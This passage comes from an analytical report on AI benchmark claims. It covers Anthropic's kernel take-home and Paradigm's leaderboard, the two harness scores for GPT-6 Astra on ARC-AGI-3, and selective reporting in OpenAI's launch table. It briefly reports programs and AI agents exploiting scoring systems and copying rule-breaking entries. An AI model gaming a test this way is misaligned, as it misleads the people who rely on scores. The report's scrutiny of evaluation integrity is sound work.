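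sambhavg's post doesn't mention any help from AI, though that doesn't prove there was none. Tejo, who was new to this kind of chip, got to 1,474 cycles with a great deal of help. Chatbots explained the concepts and found many small improvements at first, but as the count fell they made more mistakes. At around 2,700 cycles Tejo got stuck and asked Claude Code to work out the rest, and it got stuck too. Tejo then worked out some of the solutions and had Claude Code write them, including a better way of overlapping the stages of different batches. That brought the count to 1,514. Claude Code had chosen the wrong batch size in one line, and correcting it saved another 40 cycles.

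Other entrants used AI for smaller parts of the job. In *Beating Claude at the Kernel Optimization Challenge*, Battistela reported 1,158 cycles, with some help from language models in finding algebraic shortcuts in the hash function, which are hard to see by eye. Baidya reports that tinygrad, a software project led by George Hotz, reached 1,340 cycles with a compiler that tinygrad described as fairly generic.

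At the other extreme, dmytro left nearly everything to a model, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro in an evolutionary search described in *Solving Anthropic's Original Performance Take-Home with OpenEvolve*. The search keeps a collection of programs, picks some of them, has the model write a changed version, measures the result and adds it to the collection if it is good enough. Ten of the first 15 new programs failed, but one of the others took 2,160 cycles, slightly better than the 2,164 that Claude Opus 4 had reached after many hours in Anthropic's harness. This took about half an hour and cost about $3. Thirty more rounds saved only four more cycles and brought the total cost to $9. Like Opus 4, the search apparently never found a way past the limit of 2,048.

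dmytro tried two other models in the same setup. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 made the program less than four times faster, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no improvement in 20 rounds. Yet Sonnet 4.5 had reached 1,548 cycles in Anthropic's harness, with much more time and faster starting code. dmytro had not adjusted the settings for each model and didn't consider the comparison meaningful. It does show how little a failed attempt by one user may reveal about the best score a model can reach.

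These write-ups aren't a fair sample of the people who tried. In *Optimizing a Kernel from 147,734 to 2,333 Cycles*, shbhmrzd (2026), a beginner, noted that Anthropic had suggested not sharing solutions, but published one anyway because the score was far from good enough for a job. People with very good solutions who wanted to work at Anthropic had a reason to send them only to the company.

### The leaderboard hosted by Paradigm

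A public leaderboard gives a somewhat better view of the field. It began as a community project, and the investment firm Paradigm now hosts it independently of Anthropic. When Battistela wrote about reaching 1,158 cycles, 205 fewer than Claude's best, that score ranked 32nd, so at least 31 accounts had matched or beaten it. By October 2026, Paradigm counted 650 players and 11,757 runs.

The rules in Paradigm's *About the Anthropic Take-Home Challenge* make the first-day problem much less likely. An entrant's code runs only once, to produce a list of instructions for the simulated chip. Paradigm's server checks that list and runs it on its own copy of the simulator. The entrant's code has stopped running before scoring begins, so it can't change the number of cores or the tests. Paradigm also rejects programs that exploit the scoring system instead of doing the calculation faster.

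The server measures each program on nine new sets of random data and counts only the worst result, which stops entrants from benefiting from a lucky draw. Suppose a program runs fast on one random tree in five and slowly on the rest. If the leaderboard took the best of nine results, the program would have an 87% chance of getting its fast score. Because it takes the worst, all nine trees have to be favourable, and the chance of that is 0.2⁹, or about one in two million. Entrants may still submit up to ten programs a day and keep their best score, but each program has to pass on all nine sets.

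Paradigm lists five results from AI models alongside the entrants, for reference only:

| Model and conditions | Cycles |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, maximum effort, one four-hour run | 999 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, as reported by Anthropic | 1,363 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, maximum effort, one three-hour run | 1,378 |
| GLM 5.2 in the coding tool Opencode, repeated improvement over 48 hours | 1,404 |
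| GLM 5.2 in Opencode, one three-hour run | 1,990 |

Paradigm warns that these are single results under particular conditions and that repeat attempts may score differently. The results are a poor basis for ranking the models. Opus 4.8 comes just behind the older Opus 4.5, but it had three hours in an ordinary coding tool, while Opus 4.5 had many hours in a special harness. GLM 5.2's two results differ by 586 cycles, more than the gap between its better result and Fable 5's.

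Fable 5's score of 999 cycles may also have become easier to reach since January. By February, several people had published detailed explanations of how to get below 1,300, and corsix had described the main ideas behind a score below 1,000. A model trained later could have learned from those explanations. This would be a mild form of contamination, since the model would still have to write and schedule a working program. But it makes the score weaker evidence of independent discovery than Opus 4.5's results, which came before the exam was public.

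### What it means to beat the score

Anthropic had said that people could beat its model's score on the exam when they had no time limit, but it had published no evidence for this. One valid program with a lower cycle count is enough to show that a score is within human reach, so the outside results mostly support Anthropic's account. They show that people could beat 1,363 cycles, but not how far ahead Anthropic's best entrant was.

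These scores are also not all clearly human results. Battistela's 1,158 cycles show that a programmer with some AI assistance could beat Opus 4.5 working alone, but not that a person could do so unaided. sambhavg's 1,218 may be an unaided result. The former applicant who reported 1,112 cycles, mostly by hand, would provide the strongest evidence, but neither Anthropic nor anyone else has confirmed that score.

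A high place on the leaderboard doesn't show that a person outperformed AI, because the leaderboard doesn't distinguish people from AI. The interface described in Paradigm's *API* lets an AI agent submit programs for a user, and the leaderboard credits the user's account on X. This may be intentional, since Baidya quotes a Paradigm employee who called the exam a great test of "AI tool proficiency". A leaderboard can measure that skill well.

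Separate categories help only a little. One 2026 contest for writing fast chip programs ranked fully automatic entries separately from those in which an agent only assisted. SyFI (2026), a University of Washington team that won prizes in both categories, reported that no person had written or edited any of its code in either. By then, assistance could mean that a person chose the direction while the agent did all the programming, much as Tejo had done in the last stages of the exam.

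### What it means if nobody does

A score that nobody beats is much weaker evidence. If a lab chose 650 performance engineers at random, made sure they all tried hard, and none beat the score, it could be fairly confident that fewer than one in 200 such engineers could. If a fraction p of all such engineers could beat it, the chance of 650 failures would be (1 − p)^650, which falls below 5% once p is above about 0.46%.

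The same calculation doesn't work for an open challenge with 650 entrants. They choose to enter, so they may be beginners who want to learn or experts who expect to do well. Many of the best performance engineers already have demanding jobs and no reason to spend their evenings on a simulated chip. Effort also varies, and a leaderboard doesn't show whether someone stopped after a weekend or tried everything they knew. Baidya reached 2,375 cycles and was soon on the second page, but that result is little evidence of what Baidya could have done in a month.

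OpenAI got around part of this problem in 2019, when it let the public play against its Dota 2 system, OpenAI Five. Dota 2 is an online game in which two teams of five try to destroy each other's base. OpenAI Five had just beaten OG, one of the best professional teams. OpenAI knew that clever strategies could beat an earlier version that played one opponent at a time, and wanted to find out whether such strategies could also beat the full team. It opened the system to everyone from 18 to 21 April and automatically posted the result of every game on a public leaderboard.

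OpenAI Five won 7,215 competitive games and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. The technology site Packt Hub noted that the wins include 3,140 games the human players abandoned. Some of those players probably quit because they were losing, but even without these games the system won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Most of the players who turned up were probably weaker than OG.

The 42 losses are better evidence of the system's weaknesses. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten of those games, and three other teams each won three in a row. If every team had the same 0.6% chance of winning any game, the chance of winning three particular games in a row would be about one in five million. These teams were almost certainly much better than the rest or had found something that worked repeatedly. The overall win rate obscures this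 because it combines their games with thousands played by teams without that advantage.

OpenAI's total includes every competitive game played in those four days, even the ones that OpenAI lost and the ones that players abandoned. Anthropic, by contrast, does not appear to have published how many people sent in programs, how many of those programs were valid or what the best ones scored. The leaderboard doesn't give the total number of attempts either, because using it was optional and people who tried the exam privately left no record.

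### Challenges as recruitment

Anthropic had little need to publish such totals, because it was also looking for employees. A threshold is useful for hiring if good engineers are more likely than others to pass it, even if it proves nothing about models. corsix thought the exam was an acceptable proxy for a compiler engineer's work, and a better one without the two-hour limit. The exam leaves out several well-known difficulties, such as memory caches and instructions that take more than one cycle. Baidya reported that Hotz's company also used the exam to recruit, offering an interview to anyone who beat tinygrad's 1,340 cycles with a well-written improvement to its compiler.

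The prospect of a job attracts people who want to work in AI and gives them a reason to try hard, but people who don't want to change employers have less reason to take part. It also gives applicants a reason to make the best use of AI they can, since Anthropic didn't forbid it. A résumé and a low cycle count don't show how much of the program the applicant understands, so Anthropic would have to find that out another way.

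OpenAI had similar aims in a more recent contest, although entrants competed against each other instead of against a model's score. OpenAI's *What Parameter Golf taught us* lists finding talented people among the goals. Contestants trained small language models to predict text as accurately as possible. The model and its training code had to fit in 16 megabytes, and training could take at most ten minutes on eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. More than 1,000 people sent in over 2,000 entries in eight weeks, and the vast majority mentioned using AI agents.

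Those agents caused a problem much like the one on the first day of Anthropic's challenge. When an entry broke the rules and scored unusually well, other people's agents sometimes copied and developed the idea. At times OpenAI received hundreds of entries a day, too many for its staff to read, so it built an AI system to pick out those that needed human review. Before accepting any record score on the main leaderboard, OpenAI repeated the run itself.

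## Two scores for one model: GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark scores AI systems by comparing them with people on 135 short games, whereas Anthropic compared its model with people on a single task and kept the best human score secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released the benchmark in March 2026 to measure how efficiently AI systems learn something new. On 3 September, the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, the foundation published two scores for the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% on the same set of games with a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

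### Games without instructions

A game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, and the grid changes only after a move, so quick reactions don't help. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the benchmark, explains that the designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go" so that players couldn't rely on such knowledge. The first level of each game is an easy introduction, and later levels combine rules the player has already worked out.

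Anyone can play 25 of the games, and another 55 are for an annual contest. The official scores of frontier models come from the remaining 55, the semi-private test set. ARC Prize keeps these games from the public but has to send them to a developer's servers when it tests that developer's model. Developers must agree not to retain the games, though ARC Prize acknowledges in its testing policy that some may leak over time.

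The score depends on how many moves a model needs. For each level it completes, it earns

(h/a)²,

where a is the number of moves the model made and h is the human baseline for that level. If the baseline is 10 moves and the model takes 20, it gets 25% of the credit. If it takes 100, it gets 1%. A model that beats the baseline earns a small bonus, up to a cap. Only moves in the game count, so a model can reason for as long as it likes between them. To limit costs, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times the human number of moves, when finishing the level would earn at most 4% anyway.

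Later levels count more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. A model that finishes the first four levels as efficiently as people but fails the last gets (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 67%, while one that finishes all five but takes twice as many moves as people gets only 25%. Astra's 62.7% is therefore not the share of games it solved.

### The human baseline

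The foundation paid 486 members of the public to play candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco, with ten people trying each game. The baseline for a level is the median number of moves among the players who completed it. It excludes people who gave up or ran out of time, so it is a higher standard than a typical tester's performance. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of its ten players solved every level, which is why it says humans can solve 100% of the games. OpenAI estimated from the foundation's records of play that the average tester would have scored 48%.

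The baseline is easier to beat for another reason. Testers earned a $5 bonus for each game they solved and nothing extra for saving moves, so they had little reason to plan carefully when trying things out was quicker. Models aren't told that moves affect their score either, but a model that usually reasons at length before each move will use fewer moves, and the score doesn't count the extra reasoning.

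### What each harness remembers

When ARC-AGI-3 came out, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%, still puzzlingly low for a model that had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed and solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score largely to how the standard harness handled the model's memory.

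With that harness, the model receives the current grid as text at the start of each turn, along with the earlier conversation. It reasons in private and then writes a visible reply, which can include notes and ends with a move. The harness makes the move and keeps the reply but discards the private reasoning. On the next turn, the model can see its previous moves and any notes it wrote, but not the private plans and guesses that led to those moves.

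The standard harness also drops the oldest messages once the conversation exceeds 175,000 characters. At 4,096 cells per grid, the conversation can hold at most about 42 grids. One level in the public games takes people about 50 moves, so a model can lose access to the start of a level before it reaches the end.

OpenAI changed both settings. Its version kept the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, so the model no longer had to work out the game again before every move. When the conversation grew too long, the model replaced the older part with a summary, a step called compaction. OpenAI uses the same two settings in ChatGPT and in its coding product, Codex. On the 25 public games, the two changes raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it produced to about a sixth of the earlier amount.

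In the dispute that followed, ARC Prize answered that a standardized setup without any company's special settings keeps the comparison fair, according to the technology news site The Decoder. By September, the foundation was running both kinds of test itself. It calls the version with a company's own memory features the Provider Adapter harness.

### Astra's scores by reasoning effort

The foundation tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort with each harness. The scores are for the semi-private games. The costs are based on OpenAI's public prices and rounded to the nearest hundred dollars.

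| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

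With OpenAI's memory features, reasoning effort has little effect on Astra's score. Astra scored 96.7% with reasoning turned off, 34 points more than its best result with the standard harness. The scores from low to max effort differ by less than two points and don't rise steadily, so small differences in a single run could explain their order. OpenAI's launch table uses the highest score at any effort level. Selecting among runs this way raises the result only slightly here, from 98.6% at maximum effort to 99.9%.

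With the standard harness, effort makes a large difference, though Astra oddly scored twice as high with no reasoning (35.2%) as with low effort (17.5%). The foundation ran each setting only once, but chance is an unlikely explanation for the 17.7-point gap. A game score between 0 and 1 can't vary more than a pass-or-fail result with the same average, so the usual standard error formula for pass-or-fail tasks gives an upper limit. For 55 games, the standard error is at most 6.4 points for the 35.2% and 5.1 for the 17.5%, or about 8.2 for the difference if the two results are independent, which is less than half the gap.

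ARC Prize doesn't explain the reversal, but the design of the harness suggests a reason. With private reasoning turned off, a model may do more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the standard harness keeps, while at low effort it may do a little thinking in private, which the harness discards. The scores in the other column fit this explanation, since "none" no longer beats "low" when the harness keeps everything.

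The maximum-effort runs were the cheapest with both harnesses, even though more reasoning per move usually costs more. A model that plays badly makes many more moves before it finishes or reaches the limit, and it rereads the history each time. Even the most expensive run with the Provider Adapter cost less than the cheapest run with the standard harness.

These are large sums for a test of 55 short games. The 99.9% run cost about $342 per game, while the foundation paid human testers about $13 for each game they tried, before bonuses. All 12 runs exceeded the $10,000 limit per run in the foundation's testing policy, and the notes on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* say it shows only systems that cost less than that. The foundation may have made an exception for Astra or failed to update the rule. Few outsiders could afford to repeat every run in the table, even if they had access to the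 games.

Astra's notes help explain how it reached 62.7% without access to its earlier reasoning. It invented a compact shorthand for each game to record the positions of objects, the controls and the planned order of moves. In one game it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise. Good notes make up for part of what the standard harness discards, and the 37-point gap between the two best scores roughly measures what the notes didn't preserve.

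### A comparison across two harnesses

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% in the same row as 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI said that it had used its own harness for Astra, changing two settings "to better match real-world performance", and that the changes did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The footnote applied only to Astra, so readers had to infer that the other two models' scores came from the standard harness.

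Many news reports repeated the comparison between 99.9% and 7.8% without the footnote. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledged that the site's own launch coverage had done so. Other launch-day reports were more careful. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) gave both of Astra's scores and explained that they came from different harnesses.

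The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, both with the standard harness at maximum effort. That is an eightfold increase in less than two months, far too large to be due to chance. Of the 92 points between 7.8% and 99.9%, about 55 come from the new model and 37 from the change of harness.

The foundation doesn't appear to have published a semi-private score for Sol with OpenAI's settings, so the same comparison isn't possible with the Provider Adapter. The nearest figure is the 38.3% OpenAI measured on the public games. If Sol scored about the same on the semi-private games, Astra's lead with OpenAI's settings would be around 60 points instead of 92.

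The comparison with Opus 5 also needs to account for effort level. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that the foundation had little time before that model's release and tested it only at high effort. The closest comparison is therefore between Opus 5's 30.2% and Astra's 54.8% at high effort with the standard harness. Even this is approximate, since "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning at the two companies.

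The launch post also quotes Greg Kamradt, the foundation's president, as saying that Astra beat the human baseline for moves on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". That result comes from the maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter, in which Astra used 51.7% fewer moves per level on average. The 99.9% figure comes from a different run, and neither run used the standard harness.

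### The case for each harness

The foundation designed its standard harness to test every model under the same conditions. The harness gives each model the information needed to solve a game and lets the model decide what to write down. A difference between two models' scores therefore can't come from one company having built better software around its model. ARC Prize also believes a future AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI with broadly human abilities) should be able to solve the games under these conditions.

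It had evidence that scores achieved with a harness can be misleading. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with three of the public games. On a variant of another game, the harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On a different game, the model scored 0% with and without it. A high score with such a harness may depend on how well its designers anticipated a particular game, and is little evidence of whether the model could cope with a new one.

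OpenAI's settings are a different kind of help, because they only let the model keep its earlier reasoning and don't give it a strategy for playing games. OpenAI trains its models to work with that reasoning available, and they run that way in ChatGPT and Codex. A test that removes the reasoning measures the model under conditions that few customers of those products will encounter.

The human testers also remembered their thinking from one move to the next, so the Provider Adapter matches the human test more closely on this point. The foundation's policy is to give people and AI systems the same test as far as possible.

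Identical test conditions can also affect companies unequally. A harness that saves only visible replies favours models that put most of their thinking into those replies over models that keep it private. The Decoder reported disagreement over whether the foundation had tested Sol through an older OpenAI interface that lacked some newer features.

The Provider Adapter's weakness is that outsiders can't see all of it. Even the foundation can't see the saved reasoning, so it has to rely on the company's description of what its system preserves. Each company also designs its own memory features, so a difference between two models may again come from the software. A company could tune those features for puzzle games and describe them as general, although OpenAI's settings were documented and open to any developer who used its service.

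The 99.9% score is therefore the better guide to how Astra will perform in OpenAI's products, because the harness is part of what customers buy. For judging whether Astra is a better model than Opus 5, the standard scores are the better starting point, although a harness may suit one company's models more than another's.

The foundation decided to report both scores from then on and to label each result. In March, it had instead planned to use no special harness for official scores. But it had predicted in its paper that the most general ideas from harness research would eventually become part of the companies' own services, which is roughly what happened with OpenAI's memory features.

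### Scores by November 2026

By November, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all had models that scored above 97%. ARC Prize's *Results*, a summary page with one score per model for each benchmark, lists 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the 100% came from the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize doesn't state on the summary page which harness produced the other two scores.

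OpenAI's model scored about two points higher than Anthropic's, which is weak evidence that it is better. All three scores are so close to the maximum that the benchmark is saturated.

The summary page also repeats the problem with OpenAI's launch table. It lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in the same column, although the two scores come from different harnesses.

### Nvidia's 100% on the public games

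Two weeks before the Astra launch, the chip company Nvidia reported a perfect score with another company's model. TNW later wrote that Nvidia's harness took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level, but didn't say which games it had played. According to NVIDIA (2026), the harness completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games and scored 100%. The 30.2% is the foundation's result for the semi-private games, so the increase reflects both the harness and a change of games.

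Nvidia originally built the system, called AVO, to write faster programs for its chips. One agent inspects the situation, plans, acts and checks the result. It has a permanent memory and can use tools such as code. A second agent monitors the first and steps in when it gets stuck. Nvidia connected AVO to the games through a new set of tools but didn't change the underlying agent, so the harness is more general than one written for particular puzzles.

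Even so, a perfect score on the public games is weaker evidence than one on the semi-private set, because anyone can study the public games in advance. To make this point, the foundation released a program that scores 100% on all of them by replaying human moves. Nvidia's system did far more than replay moves, but the score alone doesn't reveal how much its designers or the model had learned from games that had been public for months. The foundation therefore doesn't put public scores on its official leaderboard.

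It is also unclear which set is harder. In its paper, the foundation called the private games much more difficult. In its testing policy in November, it called the public games harder than the semi-private ones and expected models to do better on the semi-private set. With the standard harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper.

The foundation doesn't release the other two sets for general academic use, as *Schema* (2026) explains, so outside researchers have little choice but to use the public games. Schema, another harness, has a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against what happens and use it to plan. In July, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reported 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

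Sol has three scores on the same 25 games: 13.3% with the standard harness, 38.3% with OpenAI's memory settings and 95.35% with Schema. The Schema score includes some selection, because when Sol scored below 80% on a game, Zeng and colleagues reran it at higher effort and kept the better result. Still, the three scores show what a harness can add more clearly than Nvidia's 30.2% and 100% do, because the model and the games stay the same.

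### The claim that AGI had arrived

In *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, Franzen (2026) reported that OpenAI thought Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. The title quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who closed a press briefing on launch day with those words.

ARC Prize called Astra a major milestone and a "step-function change" in what frontier models can do, but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Its co-founder Mike Knoop said the evidence for calling Astra AGI was still lacking. When the foundation released the benchmark, it had said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a model was AGI.

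The two organizations define AGI differently. OpenAI means highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A set of puzzle games can't show whether a model meets that definition, whatever the harness, and much of Brockman's argument at the briefing was about Astra's ability to use ordinary software. TNW therefore overstates the benchmark's role when it says OpenAI declared the AGI era "on the strength of" the 99.9% score.

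ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. The benchmark is much closer to this definition, and the result did surprise the foundation, which had expected before the launch that models would need many more moves than people even in games they solved. Astra and other recent models tend to play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules.

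But "any skill" covers much more than these games, which have fixed rules, a definite goal and no randomness. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about language models, made a similar objection in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He found the model impressive but expected it to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

The foundation had another reason for caution, because it had said that an AGI should be able to solve the games with only its own notes, as the standard harness requires, and Astra's best score with that harness was 62.7%. Critics of the harness can reply that a person who forgot their thoughts after every move might not do well either. The foundation has not published a test of people under the same condition, so nobody knows what human score to compare with Astra's.

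## What the GPT-6 Astra launch table included, left out and changed

The 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 was one entry in a 40-row table. In its launch post of 3 September 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and with four rivals: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rows cover computer use, office work, coding, mathematics, science, cybersecurity and safety. OpenAI noted below the table that scores are "the maximum at any effort", so it could have tested a model at several levels of reasoning effort and printed only the best result. It did not give the effort level or cost for any row.

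### Blank cells and private tests

The table has 160 cells for the four rivals' scores, and 89 are blank. Thirteen rows have no rival score. Fable 5.1, Anthropic's newest model at the time, has scores in 17 rows, and Gemini 3.8 Flash has scores in eight.

OpenAI explained a few of the gaps. It left both Fable models out of three life-science benchmarks because they refuse most of the questions, so their scores would mainly have measured Anthropic's safeguards. But those rows are also blank for Opus 5, which has looser safeguards. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5* had described it as the company's most capable generally available model for scientific research.

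A rival's score may be missing for practical reasons, not because it would have been high. Testing costs money, and OpenAI ran some cybersecurity tests with its own models' production safeguards turned off, which it couldn't do with a rival's model. OpenAI's own model Sol also has two blanks. One is on a safety test for which only Astra has a score. The other is on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions, where Astra scored 57.2% with tools and the three Claude models scored between 63.6% and 65.0%. Without Sol's score on that exam, readers can't tell whether Astra did better than Sol.

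OpenAI included the Humanity's Last Exam row, which it could have left out. Astra trails at least one Claude model in five of the 27 rows that include a rival. OpenAI called Astra the best model for software engineering to date, although three of those five rows are coding tests, where it trails by about a point or less.

Eight rows are labelled as internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't run, and four of those have no rival score. One advantage of a private test is that its tasks are less likely to be in the training data. For example, OpenAI built a new version of ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, from 20 vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. They all date from June to August 2026, after the April 2026 knowledge cutoff that Artificial Analysis lists for Astra. The result is less likely to be contaminated than a score on an old public test, but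 readers have to trust OpenAI's account of it.

### Where the rivals' scores came from

OpenAI took rivals' scores from several places, sometimes within a single row.

| Benchmark | Rival scores | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, offline tasks | Opus 5: 70.2% | The benchmark's authors ran the model |
| BenchCAD | Fable 5.1: 84.3%; Fable 5: 67.5%; Opus 5: 82.1% | Scores with three changes that Anthropic made to the test |
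| HealthBench Professional | Fable 5.1: 58.1%; Fable 5: 60.9%; Opus 5: 56.4% | OpenAI ran the models |
| ExploitGym | Fable 5.1: 30.4%; Fable 5: 28.4% | Scores of Mythos, which is Fable with fewer safeguards |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Fable 5.1: 52.6% | Matches Anthropic's average over ten attempts per task |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Fable 5: 21.4%; Opus 5: 30.0% | Match the public leaderboard, with three attempts per task |

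Some of these choices helped Anthropic, since Mythos probably scores higher than Fable on a test of attacks. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, however, OpenAI compared Astra's 57.9% with Fable 5.1's 55.8%. Anthropic had measured 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. Fable is the fairer comparison for most customers, because it is the version they can use, but using Mythos would have put Anthropic ahead in that row.

OpenAI also gave Astra an extra instruction on FrontierCode, the benchmark that fails a software repair if the model changes anything outside the task. It told the model to "avoid unrelated cleanup and unnecessary complexity", to create new test files only when necessary and to follow the project's conventions, which is close to what FrontierCode rewards. Unrequested changes had lowered Fable 5.1's score at high effort in Anthropic's own tests, so an instruction like this could plausibly raise a score by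 a few points.

OpenAI disclosed the instruction's full text and said that it resembled part of the one Astra receives in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI also said it hadn't optimized the wording for the test. If so, the score is a fair measure of Codex. It is less clearly a fair comparison of Astra with Claude, because OpenAI didn't publish a score without the instruction or report that the Claude models had received it. Even with the instruction, Astra scored 64.5% on the larger version of the benchmark, just behind Fable 5's 64.9%.

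### The arithmetic of choosing the best run

Publishing the best of several runs raises a score even when the settings make no difference. Suppose a model is equally good at six effort levels, and random error is independent and equally likely to raise or lower each measured score. The probability that all six fall below the true score is (1/2)⁶, or less than 2%, so the highest is almost always too high.

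If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best of k runs exceeds the true score on average by

σ × e_k, where e_k = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx.

Here σ is the standard deviation of the error, φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ is its cumulative probability. The average value of the largest of k draws from that distribution, e_k, is 0.56 for two draws, 1.27 for six and 1.87 for twenty. With six settings, the expected excess is 1.27 × 1.5, or about 1.9 points. If one developer publishes the best of six runs and another publishes a single run, two equally good models will appear about 1.9 points apart on average.

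An error of 1.5 points is realistic. Bjarnason and colleagues found gaps of 2.2 to 6.0 points between the highest and lowest scores across ten identical runs. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so those gaps imply errors of roughly 0.7 to 2 points.

The excess shrinks when one setting really is much better than the others, because that setting then scores highest nearly every time, with or without a lucky run. Averaging five runs for each of the six scores also reduces the expected excess, from 1.9 to about 0.85 points, because the error falls from 1.5 to about 0.7.

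Choosing the best setting is legitimate if customers can choose it too, the developer names it, and the developer does the same for rivals' models. The developer can remove the remaining bias by using one group of runs to pick the setting, then publishing the score from a fresh run at that setting. OpenAI's rule only partly meets these conditions. Customers can change the effort level, but they don't know which level produced each score, and there may be no single level that achieves all the scores in the column. For Opus 5, Anthropic instead plotted scores against cost at each effort level.

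In at least one row, OpenAI did limit the score to a single attempt. The table lists Astra at 88.0% on SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without its source code. Astra solved 99.2% within four attempts, but OpenAI reported that figure only in the text.

### Headline gains and an outside index

In the post's first paragraphs, OpenAI highlighted Astra's scores of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 (Sol had scored 7.8%), 100% on ExploitBench (Sol 78.5%) and 98% on the hardest level of FrontierMath (Sol 83.0%). OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark. The Next Web (2026) repeated two of the comparisons with Sol in its launch coverage and added Astra's improvement on Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Sol had scored 37.3%.

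The same table includes Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into one number. Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9. Fable 5.1 scored 65.7, and Opus 5 and Fable 5 also beat Astra, although OpenAI introduced Astra as the world's most intelligent model. On Artificial Analysis's index for coding agents, Astra scored only 1.9 points higher than Sol.

The index is useful because OpenAI didn't choose its tests. An average also rises less than its most improved component, and a developer naturally opens a launch post with the most improved results. The rest of OpenAI's table supports this reading. Of the thirty capability rows that give percentages for both Astra and Sol, half show a gain of less than 7 points. Astra improved by 1.4 points on the coding benchmark DeepSWE, 1.1 on the web-research benchmark BrowseComp and 0.4 on LifeSciBench.

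The large gains can still be real. Astra's lead over Sol on ARC-AGI-3 remains very large when both models use the same harness, and an index can miss the kinds of work in which a model has changed most. The table as a whole describes a model that was far better than its predecessor at some things and about the same at others. Index scores also go out of date quickly. Artificial Analysis now gives Astra 57, presumably on a newer version of the index, so that number can't be compared with the 61.2.

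### What OpenAI changed after publication

OpenAI published the post shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different numbers. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, a Fortune article, Forlini (2026) compared archived versions and found that some scores were still changing the next day. OpenAI later changed some of them again.

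| Result | First archived version | Changed to | After the article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate, Astra | 4.2% | 2%, then 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Hallucination rate, Sol | 12.2% | 9.4%, then 12.2% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, Sol | 83% | 80.5%, then 83% | 83.0% |
| New ExploitBench, Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| HealthBench Professional, Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
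| HealthBench Professional, Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

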